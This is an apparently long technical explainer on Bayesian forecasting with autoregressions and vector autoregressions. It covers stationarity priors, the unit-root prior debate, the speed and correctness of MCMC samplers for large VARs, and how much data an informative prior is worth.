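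Using the stationary distribution for the first value y(0) has roughly the same effect as adding an observation in which the series stayed at y(0) from one period to the next. On a plot of each value against the previous one, that point lies on the 45-degree line and pulls the fitted slope towards 1. In one simulated series, it moved the estimate from 0.93 to 0.96. This result is for models with an unknown constant and may not extend to models with more lags.

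This choice matters more when the series is shorter. The shop's first month carries as much information about its average as the next nine together, and a forecaster who takes that month as given loses that information. A model with 12 lags takes the first 12 months as given, which is half the data. But assuming that the first value comes from the stationary distribution is a strong assumption for a series that began recently or in unusual conditions. Under that assumption, a first value far from the average counts as evidence of high persistence, as it did for Spain under Jeffreys's prior. This inference is wrong for a newly launched product, whose first month is low because of the launch.

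### Independent priors on the lags

A series is stationary if its mean, variance and autocorrelations do not change over time. For an AR(1) this requires φ to lie between −1 and 1. At exactly 1 the series has a unit root, so shocks never die out, and beyond 1 it explodes. A standard normal prior on φ gives the stationary values a probability of only 0.68.

With two lags, the stationarity condition requires φ₂ to lie between −1 and 1 and φ₁ to be smaller in absolute value than 1 − φ₂. The coefficient pairs that satisfy it form a triangle. Independent standard normal priors give this triangle a probability of 0.42, so together they favour explosive models, although each prior looks as mild as before.

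Each added lag lowers the prior probability that the model is stationary. *Enforcing stationarity through the prior in vector autoregressions* (Heaps, 2020) gives a formula for the volume of the stationary region with any number of lags. Multiplying that volume by the highest value of the normal prior density gives an upper limit on the probability. The limit is 0.18 for four lags and less than one in 25,000 for the 12 lags of a typical monthly model. A tighter prior makes stationarity much more probable. With a standard deviation of 0.5 on each of two lag coefficients, the probability is 0.83.

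A long series outweighs a prior that allows explosive coefficients, because those coefficients fit it badly. A short series may leave them some posterior probability, and even a little can greatly inflate the variance of a distant forecast. Suppose the posterior for an AR(1) gives 95% probability to φ = 0.8 and 5% to φ = 1.2. One step ahead, the two values give similar forecasts. After 24 steps, the forecast variance is 2.8σ² under the first value and about 14,400σ² under the second, so the average weighted by these probabilities is roughly 720σ².

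### Imposing stationarity or leaving it to the data

The simplest remedy is a prior that gives non-stationary models no probability. *Dynamic models* sets out the Bayesian objection that no finite series can be known to be stationary, so the requirement is artificial and the data should indicate whether it holds. The slides also list reasons to require stationarity, namely the convergence of estimates in long samples, the identification of the parameters, and common practice.

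The best reason for a forecaster to impose stationarity is that it keeps the variance of distant forecasts from growing without limit. Heaps considers this reasonable for a series once the analyst has removed trends and seasons. But the restriction excludes the random walk, which describes many prices and economic totals well. Jarociński and Marcet note that numerous forecasting studies found that making a VAR more persistent was crucial for better forecasts.

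The difference between φ = 0.97 and a unit root matters more at longer horizons. One step ahead, the forecast variance is σ² in both cases. Forty steps ahead, it is about 15σ² with φ = 0.97 and 40σ² with a unit root. The difference is therefore mostly negligible when forecasting next month's sales but important when forecasting pension costs.

Leamer (1991), in *Comment on 'To Criticize the Critics'*, argues that the prior for φ should depend on what the series is and how often it is measured. For the quarterly American savings rate, Leamer's prior would rise from zero at φ = 0 up to φ = 1 and then drop sharply. For yearly real stock prices it would peak near 1.03, because in an AR(1) without a constant only a value above 1 can produce the expected return of 3% a year. Restricting φ to stationary values would therefore suit the savings rate but contradict the prior for stock prices. The time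 unit matters because a monthly φ of 0.97 is a yearly φ of 0.69, so a prior that is flat on one scale is not flat on the other.

### The dispute over the unit root

Leamer was commenting on a dispute over which prior contains no information. Sims and Uhlig (1991), in *Understanding Unit Rooters*, had criticized the standard tests for a unit root. Researchers often read a test's p-value, which measures how surprising the data would be if the hypothesis were true, as the probability of the hypothesis. In large samples the p-value is usually close to the Bayesian probability, but Sims and Uhlig showed that this approximation fails near a unit root. There the least-squares estimate has a skewed distribution across samples, while the flat-prior posterior from any one sample is symmetric. They concluded that no single prior could justify reading p-values as probabilities of hypotheses.

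Phillips (1990), in *To Criticize the Critics*, replied that the flat prior is itself informative. It leaves out what is known in advance about how φ affects a series, and so biases the results towards stationarity. Phillips preferred Jeffreys's prior, whose density is proportional to the square root of the information the data are expected to provide about φ. Because φ can be estimated more precisely when a series is persistent, this prior favours high values. For an AR(1) with no constant, a starting value of zero and 50 observations, its density relative to that at φ = 0 is five times as high at φ = 1 and 80 times as high at φ = 1.1.

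Phillips tested both priors on simulated random walks of 50 observations. Schotman and Van Dijk (1991), in *On Bayesian Routes to Unit Roots*, report the average posterior probability that φ was 1 or more:

| Model fitted to the random walk | Flat prior | Jeffreys's prior |
|---|---|---|
| φ alone | 0.389 | 0.625 |
| φ, a constant and a trend | 0.046 | 0.298 |

Neither prior does badly in the first row. The true value is exactly 1, so a forecaster should expect an answer near one half from a short series. In the second row the flat prior puts nearly all the probability on the wrong answer, because a straight trend plus temporary deviations can look like most short random walks. The choice of prior also affected conclusions about real data. Phillips examined 14 long American economic series, and all but three appeared to return to a fixed trend under flat priors, while seven showed evidence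 of permanent shocks under the ignorance priors.

Stock (1991), in *Bayesian Approaches to the 'Unit Root' Problem*, reports that in simulations with a unit root, a constant, a trend and 100 observations, flat-prior 95% intervals contained the true value of φ only 39% of the time. Stock did not call this a mistake in the Bayesian calculation. The 95% averages over values of φ drawn from the prior, given the data, whereas the 39% refers to repeated samples with φ fixed at 1. But Stock found the gap disturbing, and took the disagreement over priors as a sign that Bayesian results are a poor way to report evidence to other researchers. Sims (1991), in *Comment on 'To Criticize the Critics,' by Peter C. B. Phillips*, wrote that Phillips had dealt "only indirectly" with the central argument, that inference should depend on the observed data and not on samples that never occurred.

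Phillips's alternative also had problems. Schotman and Van Dijk objected that the probability of φ ≥ 1 combines the unit root with explosive models, which have a very different meaning. A posterior concentrated just below 1 is better evidence for a unit root than one that peaks far above 1. Leamer objected that Jeffreys's prior changes with the sample size. In the example above, doubling the series to 100 observations raises the relative density at φ = 1.1 from 80 to about 6,600, although nothing about the economy has changed.

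The effect of a flat prior also depends on how the model is written. Schotman and Van Dijk rewrote the model as a straight trend plus an AR(1) deviation, which describes the same series, and put flat priors on the new parameters. The posterior then gave the unit root a probability of one, whatever the data. With a unit root, the level of the trend line drops out of the model, so the likelihood is the same for every level. Integrating that likelihood under a flat prior over an infinite range of levels gives an infinite total.

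Neither side found a prior free of information, and Leamer thought that none exists. He advised trying a range of reasonable priors and reporting how far the answer moves. The data may not settle the matter. From 162 quarters of American output, Stock calculated a 90% confidence interval of 0.49 to 1.05 for the yearly φ. About half of a shock is gone within a year if φ is 0.49, and shocks grow if it is 1.05.

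Part of the disagreement disappears once the first observation is treated consistently, as Jarociński and Marcet showed, but only when the constant is unknown. The disagreement remains in Sims and Uhlig's original model, which has no constant to estimate.

### Stationary priors for vector autoregressions

In a VAR the stationary region has no simple shape, and for many years forecasters had no practical way to put a prior on it. For a single series, forecasters solved this by replacing the model's coefficients with partial autocorrelations. The partial autocorrelation at lag 2 is the correlation between values two steps apart after allowing for the value in between. Any partial autocorrelations between −1 and 1 give a stationary model, so the forecaster can choose a prior for each one separately. With two lags, the coefficients are φ₁ = ψ₁(1 − ψ₂) and φ₂ = ψ₂, where ψ₁ and ψ₂ are the partial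 autocorrelations at lags 1 and 2. For example, ψ₁ = 0.8 and ψ₂ = −0.5 give φ₁ = 1.2 and φ₂ = −0.5, which is stationary even though φ₁ is above 1.

Heaps extended this to VARs, where each partial autocorrelation becomes a matrix. A second step converts these matrices into unrestricted ones, to which the forecaster can give ordinary normal priors. With one series, an unrestricted number a corresponds to the partial autocorrelation a/√(1 + a²), which always lies between −1 and 1. *Bayesian inference on the order of stationary vector autoregressions* (2023) builds on this method to estimate the number of lags as well.

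Heaps compared this prior with two that allow non-stationary models, using quarterly American data and four lags. One was a Minnesota prior, which centres each series on a simple forecast from its own past and pulls the other coefficients towards zero. The other gave the coefficients independent normal priors of roughly matching spread. Heaps fitted the models to 156 quarters and scored them on the next 40. The energy score in the table is a proper score for the joint forecast of output, inflation and the interest rate, and lower is better.

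| Series in the model | Probability of stationarity, Minnesota | Probability of stationarity, normal | Energy score, stationary prior | Energy score, Minnesota | Energy score, normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.837 | 0.905 | 1.007 |
| 10 | 0.36 | 0.85 | 0.800 | 0.854 | 0.814 |
| 20 | 0.00 | 0.0003 | 0.801 | 0.901 | 0.872 |

As the model grew, the posteriors under the two unrestricted priors moved outside the stationary region, even though the data had already been transformed to be stationary. Heaps conjectures that this is why their forecasts got worse between 10 and 20 series. But this can't fully explain the stationary prior's advantage, because with three series every posterior was entirely stationary and the stationary prior still outperformed the other two by 8% and 17%. Its other features must have helped. For inflation alone, the Minnesota prior had the better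 log score in the two larger models.

Heaps, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian inference of sparsity in stable vector autoregressive processes*, separate the two influences. Their prior can set individual coefficients exactly to zero, which the partial autocorrelations do not allow. For a VAR with one lag, it divides an unrestricted matrix of coefficients by its spectral radius (the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues) and multiplies the result by a random number between 0 and 1. The new spectral radius is therefore below 1, which makes the model stationary, and the zeros stay where they were. In simulations, a similar prior without the stationarity restriction identified the zeros less accurately when few coefficients were truly zero. The paper suggests that this prior favoured explosive models so heavily that the posterior included too many zeros to offset this.

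They then forecast the same three American series from the 20-variable model, one to eight quarters ahead. The two unrestricted priors that allowed no zeros did worst, especially at the longer horizons. Adding the stationarity restriction clearly improved the forecasts, and allowing zeros without the restriction improved them even more. The prior with both features was best for most scores and horizons. On these data, all posterior draws from the prior that only allowed zeros were stationary even without the restriction.

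## Why computing the posterior gets slower and less reliable

Heaps and colleagues could not write their posteriors as formulas, so they estimated them by simulation, as most Bayesian forecasters do. Martin and colleagues consider the alternative, multiplying the prior by the likelihood at every point on a grid of parameter values and adding up the results, feasible only for very small models because the grid grows so quickly with the number of parameters. With ten values for each parameter, the three parameters of the Spanish model need 1,000 evaluations, and the nine of the two-country VAR need a billion.

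Extra coefficients add to the forecast error however fast the computer is, and they also make the posterior take longer to compute. A forecaster who runs short of time may stop the simulation early or use an approximation, and the computed posterior then differs from the true one.

### Where the time goes

In a VAR with n series and p lags, every equation has the same k = np + 1 regressors. *Large Bayesian Vector Autoregressions* (Chan, 2019) shows how to exploit this with a conjugate prior, one whose posterior belongs to the same family of distributions. The posterior for every equation then depends on the same matrix, V⁻¹ + X′X, which has only k rows and columns. The computer factorizes this matrix once, with work proportional to k³, and can then draw independent samples directly.

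The shortcut requires V, the prior covariance of the coefficients, to be the same in every equation up to a scale factor. *Large Bayesian vector autoregressions with stochastic volatility and non-conjugate priors* (Carriero, Clark and Marcellino, 2019) points out a consequence. If a forecaster shrinks the coefficient on past growth in the inflation equation, believing that past growth is of little use for predicting inflation, the conjugate prior must shrink the effect of past growth on growth itself just as hard. The original Minnesota prior violates the condition because it shrinks other series' lags more than a series' own. Variances that change over time also rule out the shortcut, because dividing each equation by its own changing standard deviation gives every equation different regressors.

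Without the shortcut, the computer has to treat all nk coefficients together, in a matrix with nk rows and columns, each time it draws them. A Gibbs sampler, the usual form of MCMC for these models, alternates between drawing the coefficients given the error variances and drawing the variances given the coefficients, tens of thousands of times. For 20 series and four lags, the work for one draw of the coefficients is roughly as follows.

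| Approach | Matrices to factorize | Rows in each | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjugate prior | 1 | 81 | 0.5 million |
| One equation at a time | 20 | 81 | 11 million |
| All equations together | 1 | 1,620 | 4,300 million |

Estimating all n equations together takes n³ times as much work as using the conjugate prior, or 8,000 times as much for 20 series. Estimating them one at a time cuts that work by a factor of n², or 400. Joint estimation can also run out of memory. Carriero and colleagues calculate that the full covariance matrix of the coefficients would need about 330 gigabytes for 125 series and 13 lags.

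Early users of the Minnesota prior avoided the problem by fixing the error variances at rough estimates and ignoring the correlations between errors. Chan warns that this often makes forecasts of the whole distribution worse, because it leaves out the uncertainty about the variances.

### The equation-by-equation algorithm and its correction

In a 2019 paper, Carriero and colleagues proposed drawing the coefficients one equation at a time. With two series, the error in the second equation is a multiple of the first equation's shock plus a shock of its own. The algorithm drew the first equation's coefficients using only the first series as the outcome. Those coefficients determine the first shock, so the computer could subtract its effect from the second series and treat the second equation as an ordinary regression. With 20 series and 13 lags, they reported that this was 356 times as fast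 as the system-wide method.

Bognanni (2022), in *Comment on “Large Bayesian vector autoregressions with stochastic volatility and non-conjugate priors”*, proved that the algorithm generally samples from a distribution other than the posterior. When the errors of two equations are positively correlated, a surprisingly high value of the second series suggests that the first series also had a positive shock that month. Less of the first series' value then came from its own past, which is evidence about the first equation's coefficients that the algorithm ignored.

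Carriero, Chan and colleagues (2022) corrected the algorithm in *Corrigendum to "Large Bayesian vector autoregressions with stochastic volatility and non-conjugate priors"*. The new version draws each equation's coefficients given the current values of all the others, using the data from that equation and every later one. With 20 series it takes about 3.25 times as long as the faulty version. They had also found faster code for the system-wide method, which cut its time for ten draws from 255 seconds to 33. The corrected algorithm took 2.5 seconds, making it 13 times as fast as the system-wide method, and with 40 series it was 43 times as fast.

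The gap between 13 and the theoretical 400 is largely because the theoretical figure covers only the factorizations. The program must first sum products of the regressors over all the dates. Chopin, Fulop and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian inference, on-line forecasting and model choice for large VAR models*, note that for each equation the published code recomputes these sums from the data for that equation and all the later ones. With 20 series, 13 lags and 650 months, this takes roughly 9 billion operations per draw, compared with less than half a billion for the factorizations. Storing the sums would avoid most of this work.

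Carriero and colleagues re-estimated their results without the mistake and found them not much different. *Corrigendum* (Carriero, Clark and Marcellino, 2022) re-estimated an earlier study of economic uncertainty and also found small changes. Other studies that used the faulty algorithm may be less safe, because the missing evidence matters more when the errors are strongly correlated.

*BVARs and Stochastic Volatility* (2023) describes another sampler that should be faster when the series is short and the lags are many. It takes about T²n³p operations per equation instead of n³p³. By that count it is faster only when there are fewer observations than lags (T < p), which is rare even among short series.

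Splitting the errors this way also requires the forecaster to order the series. The order does not affect the draw of the coefficients, but it does affect the prior on the error covariances, because forecasters usually put separate priors on the pieces of the split. In the 2019 application the effect on forecasts was very mild. *Large Order-Invariant Bayesian VARs with Stochastic Volatility* (2021) develops a model that does not depend on the order and can still be estimated one equation at a time. In *Conditional projection methods for large-scale Bayesian VARs* (2026), which uses 37 American series, Hauzenberger and Pfarrhofer instead assume that a few common factors produce all the correlation between errors. Given the factors, the equations are separate regressions that can be estimated in any order.

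### Draws that repeat one another

Successive MCMC draws depend on one another, so 10,000 draws may contain far less information than 10,000 independent ones. Suppose a Gibbs sampler alternates between two parameters whose joint posterior is normal with correlation ρ. Each parameter's draws then follow an AR(1) with coefficient ρ². As with the average of any persistent series, dependence makes the estimate less precise: M draws estimate the posterior mean about as precisely as M(1 − ρ²)/(1 + ρ²) independent draws, a number called the effective sample size. For 10,000 draws, it is about 1,050 when ρ = 0.9 and only 100 when ρ = 0.99.

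Dependence over time produces such correlations. In an AR(2) model of a monthly series whose neighbouring values have a correlation of 0.9, last month's value and the one before it are nearly interchangeable. The data determine the sum of the two coefficients well but not how to divide it between them, so under a flat prior their posterior correlation is −0.9. Drawing both coefficients together removes the problem, so samplers use large blocks even though these need large matrices.

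The corrected algorithm uses smaller blocks than the system-wide method, so its draws are more correlated. To see whether this cancelled the gain in speed, Carriero and colleagues gave both methods the same running time. The corrected algorithm made about 14 times as many draws, and when these were thinned to match the number from the system-wide method, they were much closer to independent.

Chopin and colleagues reduced the correlation further by changing what the sampler draws. They multiply the whole VAR by the matrix that removes the correlation between errors, so each transformed equation has its own independent shock. Only the prior then links the coefficients of different equations. The information in the data grows with T while the prior's stays fixed, so the remaining correlations shrink in proportion to 1/T, but in the corrected 2022 algorithm they do not shrink.

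With 15 monthly series, nine lags and 605 observations, the new sampler produced on average 14 times as many effective draws per second for the coefficients and 3.4 times as many for the volatilities. At its typical speed, 1,000 effective draws of one month's volatility take 14 to 21 minutes, compared with 44 to 80 minutes for the older sampler. The samplers drew both the coefficients and the volatilities differently, so the experiment doesn't show how much each change contributed. The gain for coefficients should be smaller with a short series and a tight prior, because the prior's links between equations then have more influence.

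A thousand effective draws are enough for most purposes. The simulation error in the centre of the forecast is then about 3% of the forecast's standard deviation. Estimating the tails accurately takes more draws, because with a thousand the estimated fifth percentile could easily be the true fourth or sixth.

### Drawing a whole path at once

The problem is worst for the unobserved states in a state-space model. For example, a trend might follow a random walk whose yearly shocks are a tenth as large as the measurement noise. If the sampler draws each year's trend value given the values for the years before and after, each value can change only slightly per round. The overall level of the trend then has an autocorrelation of about 0.99 from one round to the next, so 10,000 rounds give about as much information as 50 independent draws.

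Forward filtering with backward sampling draws the entire path in one step. Let v be the noise variance and w the variance of the trend's shocks.

1. Go forward through the data, updating the mean m(t) and variance C(t) of the trend, given everything observed up to date t. This is the Kalman filter, a recursive use of Bayes' rule.
2. At the last date, draw the trend from a normal distribution with mean m(T) and variance C(T).
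3. Go back one date at a time. Given the value just drawn for date t + 1, the trend at date t is normal with mean m(t) + B·(s(t+1) − m(t)) and variance w·B, where B = C(t)/(C(t) + w).

The resulting path is an exact draw from the joint distribution of all the states, given the variances. The amount of computation grows in proportion to T.

Precision-based sampling also produces exact draws from the same distribution. It works with the inverse of the covariance matrix of all the states, which is zero except near its diagonal because each state depends directly only on its neighbours. Factorizing such a matrix takes work proportional to T instead of T³.

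Changing variances need one more step because the data do not depend on them linearly. Taking logarithms of the squared shocks makes the relation linear but leaves skewed noise. The usual method, which Kim, Shephard and Chib introduced in 1998, approximates that noise with a mixture of seven normal distributions and then draws the path as above. Chopin and colleagues avoid the approximation with a sampler that simulates 100 candidate values of the volatility at each date, weights them by how well they fit the data, and draws a path through them. The sampler always keeps the previous path among the candidates.

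Block sampling can still require long runs. Hiraki, Chib and Omori (2026), in *Dynamic Factor Stochastic Volatility-in-Mean VAR for Large Macroeconomic Panels*, draw the states of a 20-variable model in blocks, but still discard the first 30,000 draws and keep the next 170,000.

### When a variance is unknown

Drawing states in blocks does not make it easier to sample the variances that govern them. Suppose a coefficient θ has a normal prior with mean zero and unknown standard deviation τ, as in the hierarchical and horseshoe priors. θ will probably lie between −2 and 2 if τ is 1, but between −0.02 and 0.02 if τ is 0.01, so a plot of θ against the logarithm of τ looks like a funnel.

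Many forecasters sample such models with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, an MCMC method that follows the slope of the posterior in steps of a fixed size. Steps small enough for the neck of the funnel take a long time to cross the wide part, and larger steps overshoot in the neck. If the sampler rarely enters the neck, it underestimates the probability that τ is small, and the coefficients are shrunk too little.

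Katz and colleagues timed their Dirichlet model with different priors, each time running four chains of 1,250 iterations, including 500 of warm-up. A chain took about 10 minutes with the normal prior, 12 with the Laplace, 14 to 15 with the horseshoe and hierarchical priors, and 20 with the spike-and-slab. They attribute the spike-and-slab's slowness to a funnel created by the indicators that switch coefficients on and off. They do not say which of their models they timed, so the ratios are more informative than the minutes. The times are also per chain, and a slower chain may contain more or fewer effective draws.

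The standard remedy is to write θ as τ·z, where z has a standard normal prior, and to sample τ and z. Because τ and z are independent under the prior, the funnel disappears when the data contain little information about θ, as in a short series. With a long series, the data fix the product τ·z, so z has to fall whenever τ rises, and sampling θ directly works better. Chopin and colleagues note that neither form is best in general and that alternating between them improves the sampler.

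### What an approximation loses

Variational inference replaces simulation with optimization. The forecaster chooses a simple family of distributions, and the computer finds the member closest to the posterior. Gefang, Koop and Poon (2019), in *Variational Bayesian Inference in Large Vector Autoregressions with Hierarchical Shrinkage*, developed such methods for VARs with a hundred or more series, because slow computation limited which priors forecasters could use.

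The simplest family treats the parameters as independent. For a normal posterior, this gives the correct means but variances that are too small. If two coefficients have a correlation of −0.9, the approximate variance of each is 1 − 0.9² = 19% of its true variance. A nominal 90% interval for either coefficient then contains only 53% of the posterior probability.

One-step forecasts are less affected on average, because the approximation also ignores the correlation, and in a regression with a flat prior the two errors cancel over the sample as a whole. They do not cancel at every date, and the approximation is most overconfident just after a sharp turn. In the AR(2) example, if the last two values were both one standard deviation above average, the uncertain coefficients add 1.05σ²/T to the variance of the forecast, and the approximation gives 2σ²/T. If the series has just jumped from one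 standard deviation below average to one above, the coefficients add 20σ²/T, but the approximation still gives 2σ²/T. With 40 observations, the forecast variance after such a jump should be 1.5σ², but the approximation gives 1.05σ².

### Simulation noise when comparing models

Model averaging needs the marginal likelihood, which has a formula under a conjugate prior but usually requires simulation otherwise. Chopin and colleagues estimate it by carrying 7,500 sets of parameter values through the data, one date at a time, and reweighting each set by how well it predicted the next observation. They ran this 20 times on the same simulated data, which had four series and 640 dates after a training sample. By the last date, the variance of the estimated log marginal likelihood across runs was about 8. An error of one standard deviation, 2.8, changes the odds between two models by a factor of about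 17.

They then compared models of six American series from 2000 to early 2021. Letting the variances change raised the log marginal likelihood by about 2.17, while the models with two, four and six lags differed by no more than 0.10. If the noise was similar to that in the simulation, the ranking of lag lengths is uninformative, and even the gain from changing variances is uncertain. Earlier forecasting studies, which Chopin and colleagues also cite, give stronger evidence for changing variances.

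### Computer time and accuracy in 2026

For VARs of up to about 40 series, computer time is largely no longer an obstacle. At the speeds Carriero and colleagues measured on a desktop computer, 20,000 draws for 20 series take about 1.4 hours with the corrected algorithm and 18 hours with the system-wide method. For 40 series, the corrected algorithm takes 15 hours and the system-wide method takes 27 days. The sampler of 2026 needs fewer draws for the same precision. Testing forecasts is still slow because the forecaster has to re-estimate the model at each date. Twenty years of monthly tests at 1.4 hours each take two weeks on one computer.

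Faster samplers have improved accuracy indirectly, by making better priors and changing variances practical in large models. In the 2019 study, a 20-variable VAR with changing variances improved forecasts more than either the larger model or the changing variances did alone. But even an exact, instantaneous sampler would not remove the loss of accuracy caused by estimating many coefficients from few observations.

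## How a prior substitutes for missing observations

With 12 regressors and 40 observations, least squares gives a squared forecast error 44% above the lowest possible. More observations would reduce the excess, but an economist forecasting Spanish growth cannot collect more years of past data. An informative prior can partly substitute for the missing observations, and in simple models the forecaster can calculate how many it replaces.

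### Weighting the estimate and the prior

Take an AR(1) whose average the forecaster knows to be zero, so that φ is the only coefficient to estimate. Least squares gives an estimate e with sampling variance V. The prior for φ is normal with mean m and variance τ². The posterior is proportional to the likelihood times the prior:

exp(−(e − φ)²/2V) · exp(−(φ − m)²/2τ²)

Collecting the terms in φ gives another normal distribution. Its precision, which is one divided by its variance, is the sum of the other two precisions, 1/V + 1/τ². Its mean is

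a·e + (1 − a)·m, with a = τ²/(V + τ²)

The weight a is the estimate's share of the total precision, and the posterior variance is aV, which is always smaller than V.

Suppose the true φ is 0.6, the series has 12 observations, and the prior is normal with mean 0.4 and standard deviation 0.2. The large-sample formula (1 − φ²)/T gives a sampling variance V of 0.053, so the precision is 18.75 for the data and 25 for the prior. If the estimate is 0.7, the posterior mean is (18.75 × 0.7 + 25 × 0.4)/43.75, or 0.53. The posterior standard deviation is 0.15, compared with 0.23 for the estimate alone.

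### The same prior as artificial data

The least-squares estimate is Σxy/Σx², where x is each past value and y the value that followed it. Now add one artificial pair to the data, with x = σ/τ and y = mσ/τ. The estimate becomes

(Σxy + mσ²/τ²) / (Σx² + σ²/τ²)

This is exactly the posterior mean. With σ = 1, the prior in the example is equivalent to one extra period in which a value of 5 was followed by a value of 2. When φ is 0.6, the squared past values average 1.56, so the 12 real observations contribute about 18.75 to the denominator. The artificial observation contributes 25, as much as 16 real ones do on average. The forecaster would get the same answer by instead adding 16 periods in which 1.25 was followed by 0.5.

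Estima's *VAR*, a manual page for the forecasting program RATS, describes fitting Bayesian VARs by mixed estimation, a technique of the econometrician Henri Theil that adds artificial observations to the real ones. Each coefficient can have its own artificial observation, so an equation can have more coefficients than real observations. The manual advises tighter priors as models grow relative to the data. It describes models with 9 parameters per equation for 40 data points, 30 for 120, or 70 for 400 as average. By Leeb's formula, estimating these models by least squares would add between 21% and 34% to their squared forecast error.

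The artificial data can also be simulated from a theoretical model of the economy, as in a VAR prior described on the wiki of Dynare, a program for simulating economic models. The forecaster chooses how many simulated observations to add. Adding 40 simulated quarters to 80 real ones would give the theory about a third of the total weight.

### What a prior is worth in observations

For normal data, if each observation has variance s² and the prior has variance s²/n₀, the prior carries as much information as n₀ observations. *Predictively Consistent Prior Effective Sample Sizes* (Neuenschwander, Weber and colleagues, 2019) discusses this count for clinical trials, where researchers use it to decide how many patients to recruit. In one trial, 24 patients received a drug and only six received a placebo, because a prior based on eight earlier trials supplied much of the information about the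 placebo.

In an AR(1), the number of observations a prior is worth depends on φ, because each observation gives more information about φ when the series is persistent. A prior with a standard deviation of 0.2 is worth 25 observations if φ is 0, 16 if it is 0.6, and fewer than five if it is 0.9. Because the forecaster does not know φ, Neuenschwander and colleagues average this number over the prior, which gives 20 for the prior centred on 0.4.

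By contrast, a rough prior on the average of a persistent series can replace many observations. In the example of the shop with φ = 0.8, each month after the first adds so little information about average sales that a prior whose standard deviation equals that of one monthly shock is worth 25 further months of sales.

A prior on several coefficients can be worth a different number of observations for different combinations of them. Suppose we fit the earlier AR(2), whose neighbouring values have a correlation of 0.9, to 40 observations and give each lag coefficient an independent normal prior with a standard deviation of about 0.2. The prior is worth about two observations for the sum of the two coefficients, which the data measure well, but about 40, as many as the whole series, for their difference. *What is your Prior Worth?* (2026) makes the general point that, in models of many correlated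 variables, a prior based on a study of a given size need not be worth that number of observations.

A vague prior adds little information. Krone, Albers and Timmerman (2015), in *A comparative simulation study of AR(1) estimators in short time series*, gave φ a uniform prior between −1 and 1, which carries about as much information as two observations when φ is 0.5. In a pilot simulation of series with ten observations and φ = 0.5, the estimates under this prior averaged 0.38 with a standard deviation of 0.25. Their mean squared error was therefore 0.077, close to the 0.075 that the large-sample formula gives for least squares.

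The count is also less clear for priors that are not normal. A Student t prior has fatter tails, so it pulls hard on estimates near its centre and more weakly on distant ones. Neuenschwander and colleagues compared several published ways of counting, and for one t prior the counts ranged from 33 to 133 observations. A normal prior of the same scale would count as 100. They prefer the method that gives 67, because with it, N new observations raise the expected count by exactly N.

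The t prior's weaker pull matters when the estimate from the data is far from the prior's centre. Suppose the prior is centred on 0 with a scale of 0.2 and the estimate from 12 observations is 0.9. A normal prior moves the estimate to 0.39, while under a t prior with three degrees of freedom the most probable value is 0.64.

### When shrinkage lowers the error

The number of observations a prior is worth measures how narrow the prior is, not whether it is centred near the true value. Wang, Zhang and Yin (2025) point out in *Effective sample size estimation based on concordance between p-value and posterior probability* that most such measures ignore the data the prior is combined with and so treat every prior as beneficial. Jones, Trangucci and Chen (2020), in *Quantifying Observed Prior Impact*, distinguish the amount of information in a prior from its effect on inference from the data at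 hand. They found that this effect can vary a great deal.

The forecaster can work out how wrong a prior has to be before it does harm. Let d be the distance between the prior mean and the true φ. The posterior mean has variance a²V and bias (1 − a)d, so its expected squared error is

a²V + (1 − a)²d²

This is below V, the squared error of the unshrunk estimate, if (1 − a)²d² < (1 − a²)V. Dividing both sides by (1 − a)² gives d² < V(1 + a)/(1 − a). Neath and Langenfeld (2012), in *A Note on the Comparison of the Bayesian and Frequentist Approaches*, credit this condition to a 1994 study by Samaniego and Reneau. Substituting a = τ²/(V + τ²) turns it into

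d < √(V + 2τ²)

With 12 observations and τ = 0.2, the prior improves the estimate of φ if the prior mean is off by less than 0.37. A prior mean of 0.4 is off by 0.2 and helps, but a prior mean of 0 is off by 0.6 and makes the estimate worse. The table gives the expected squared error of the estimate for series of different lengths.

| Observations | Weight on the prior | Least squares | Prior centred on 0.4 | Prior centred on 0 |
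|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 57% | 0.053 | 0.023 | 0.127 |
| 50 | 24% | 0.0128 | 0.0097 | 0.0285 |
| 200 | 7% | 0.0032 | 0.0030 | 0.0047 |
| 1,000 | 2% | 0.00064 | 0.00063 | 0.00071 |

Three priors of the same width are each nominally equivalent to 16 observations, but their actual effect depends on where they are centred. With the prior centred on 0.4, 12 observations do as well as 28 would without a prior. This gain equals the nominal 16 because the prior mean is exactly one prior standard deviation from the true value. If the prior mean were exactly right, 12 observations would do as well as 65 without a prior. With the prior centred on 0, they do only as well as five.

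The condition is fairly easy to meet. Since V is positive, a prior mean within 1.41 prior standard deviations of the truth helps at any sample size. If true values scatter around the prior means as the priors imply, the prior helps at least 84% of the time. A badly placed prior can still help if it is wide enough. With 12 observations, a prior centred on 0, which is 0.6 away from the true value, lowers the error if its standard deviation is above 0.39. The best standard deviation equals that distance, 0.6, but it only cuts the squared error from 0.053 to 0.046. Neath and Langenfeld conclude that the Bayesian estimate loses only when the forecaster has a poor guess and also gives it too much weight.

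These figures understate the error of least squares. In the simulations by Sørbye and colleagues, averaged over values of φ, the squared error was about 50% above the large-sample formula with 15 observations and 25% above it with 30. Much of the excess comes from the downward bias that arises when the series' average is unknown. With φ = 0.6 and 12 observations, the bias is approximately −0.23, which doubles the squared error of least squares to 0.108. The prior centred on 0.4 does little to reduce the bias because its centre is also below the true φ, but it still cuts the squared error to about 0.056.

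### How much of the gain reaches the forecast

Halving the error in φ improves the forecast much less, because next period's shock remains unpredictable. The error in φ adds its square times the average squared value of the series, here 1.56σ², to the expected squared forecast error. With 12 observations, the expected squared error one step ahead is therefore 1.083σ² with least squares and 1.036σ² with the prior centred on 0.4, a reduction of 4%. Knowing φ exactly would reduce it by only 8% compared with least squares. With 200 observations, the prior reduces it by 0.04%. The prior centred on 0 would increase it by 11% with 12 observations, so a forecaster with a single coefficient has more to lose from a bad prior than to gain from a reasonable one.

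The gain is larger when an equation has many coefficients, because their errors add up. Suppose an equation has 12 mutually independent regressors and 40 observations. Each coefficient has a prior worth 16 observations, and the true coefficients scatter around the prior means as the priors imply. A standard approximation for random matrices gives a squared forecast error of about 1.25σ², 13% less than the 1.44σ² for least squares. For a 20-variable VAR with 81 coefficients per equation and 100 observations, the same calculation gives about 2.4σ² instead of 5.5σ². Regressors in a real VAR are correlated, so these figures are only rough.

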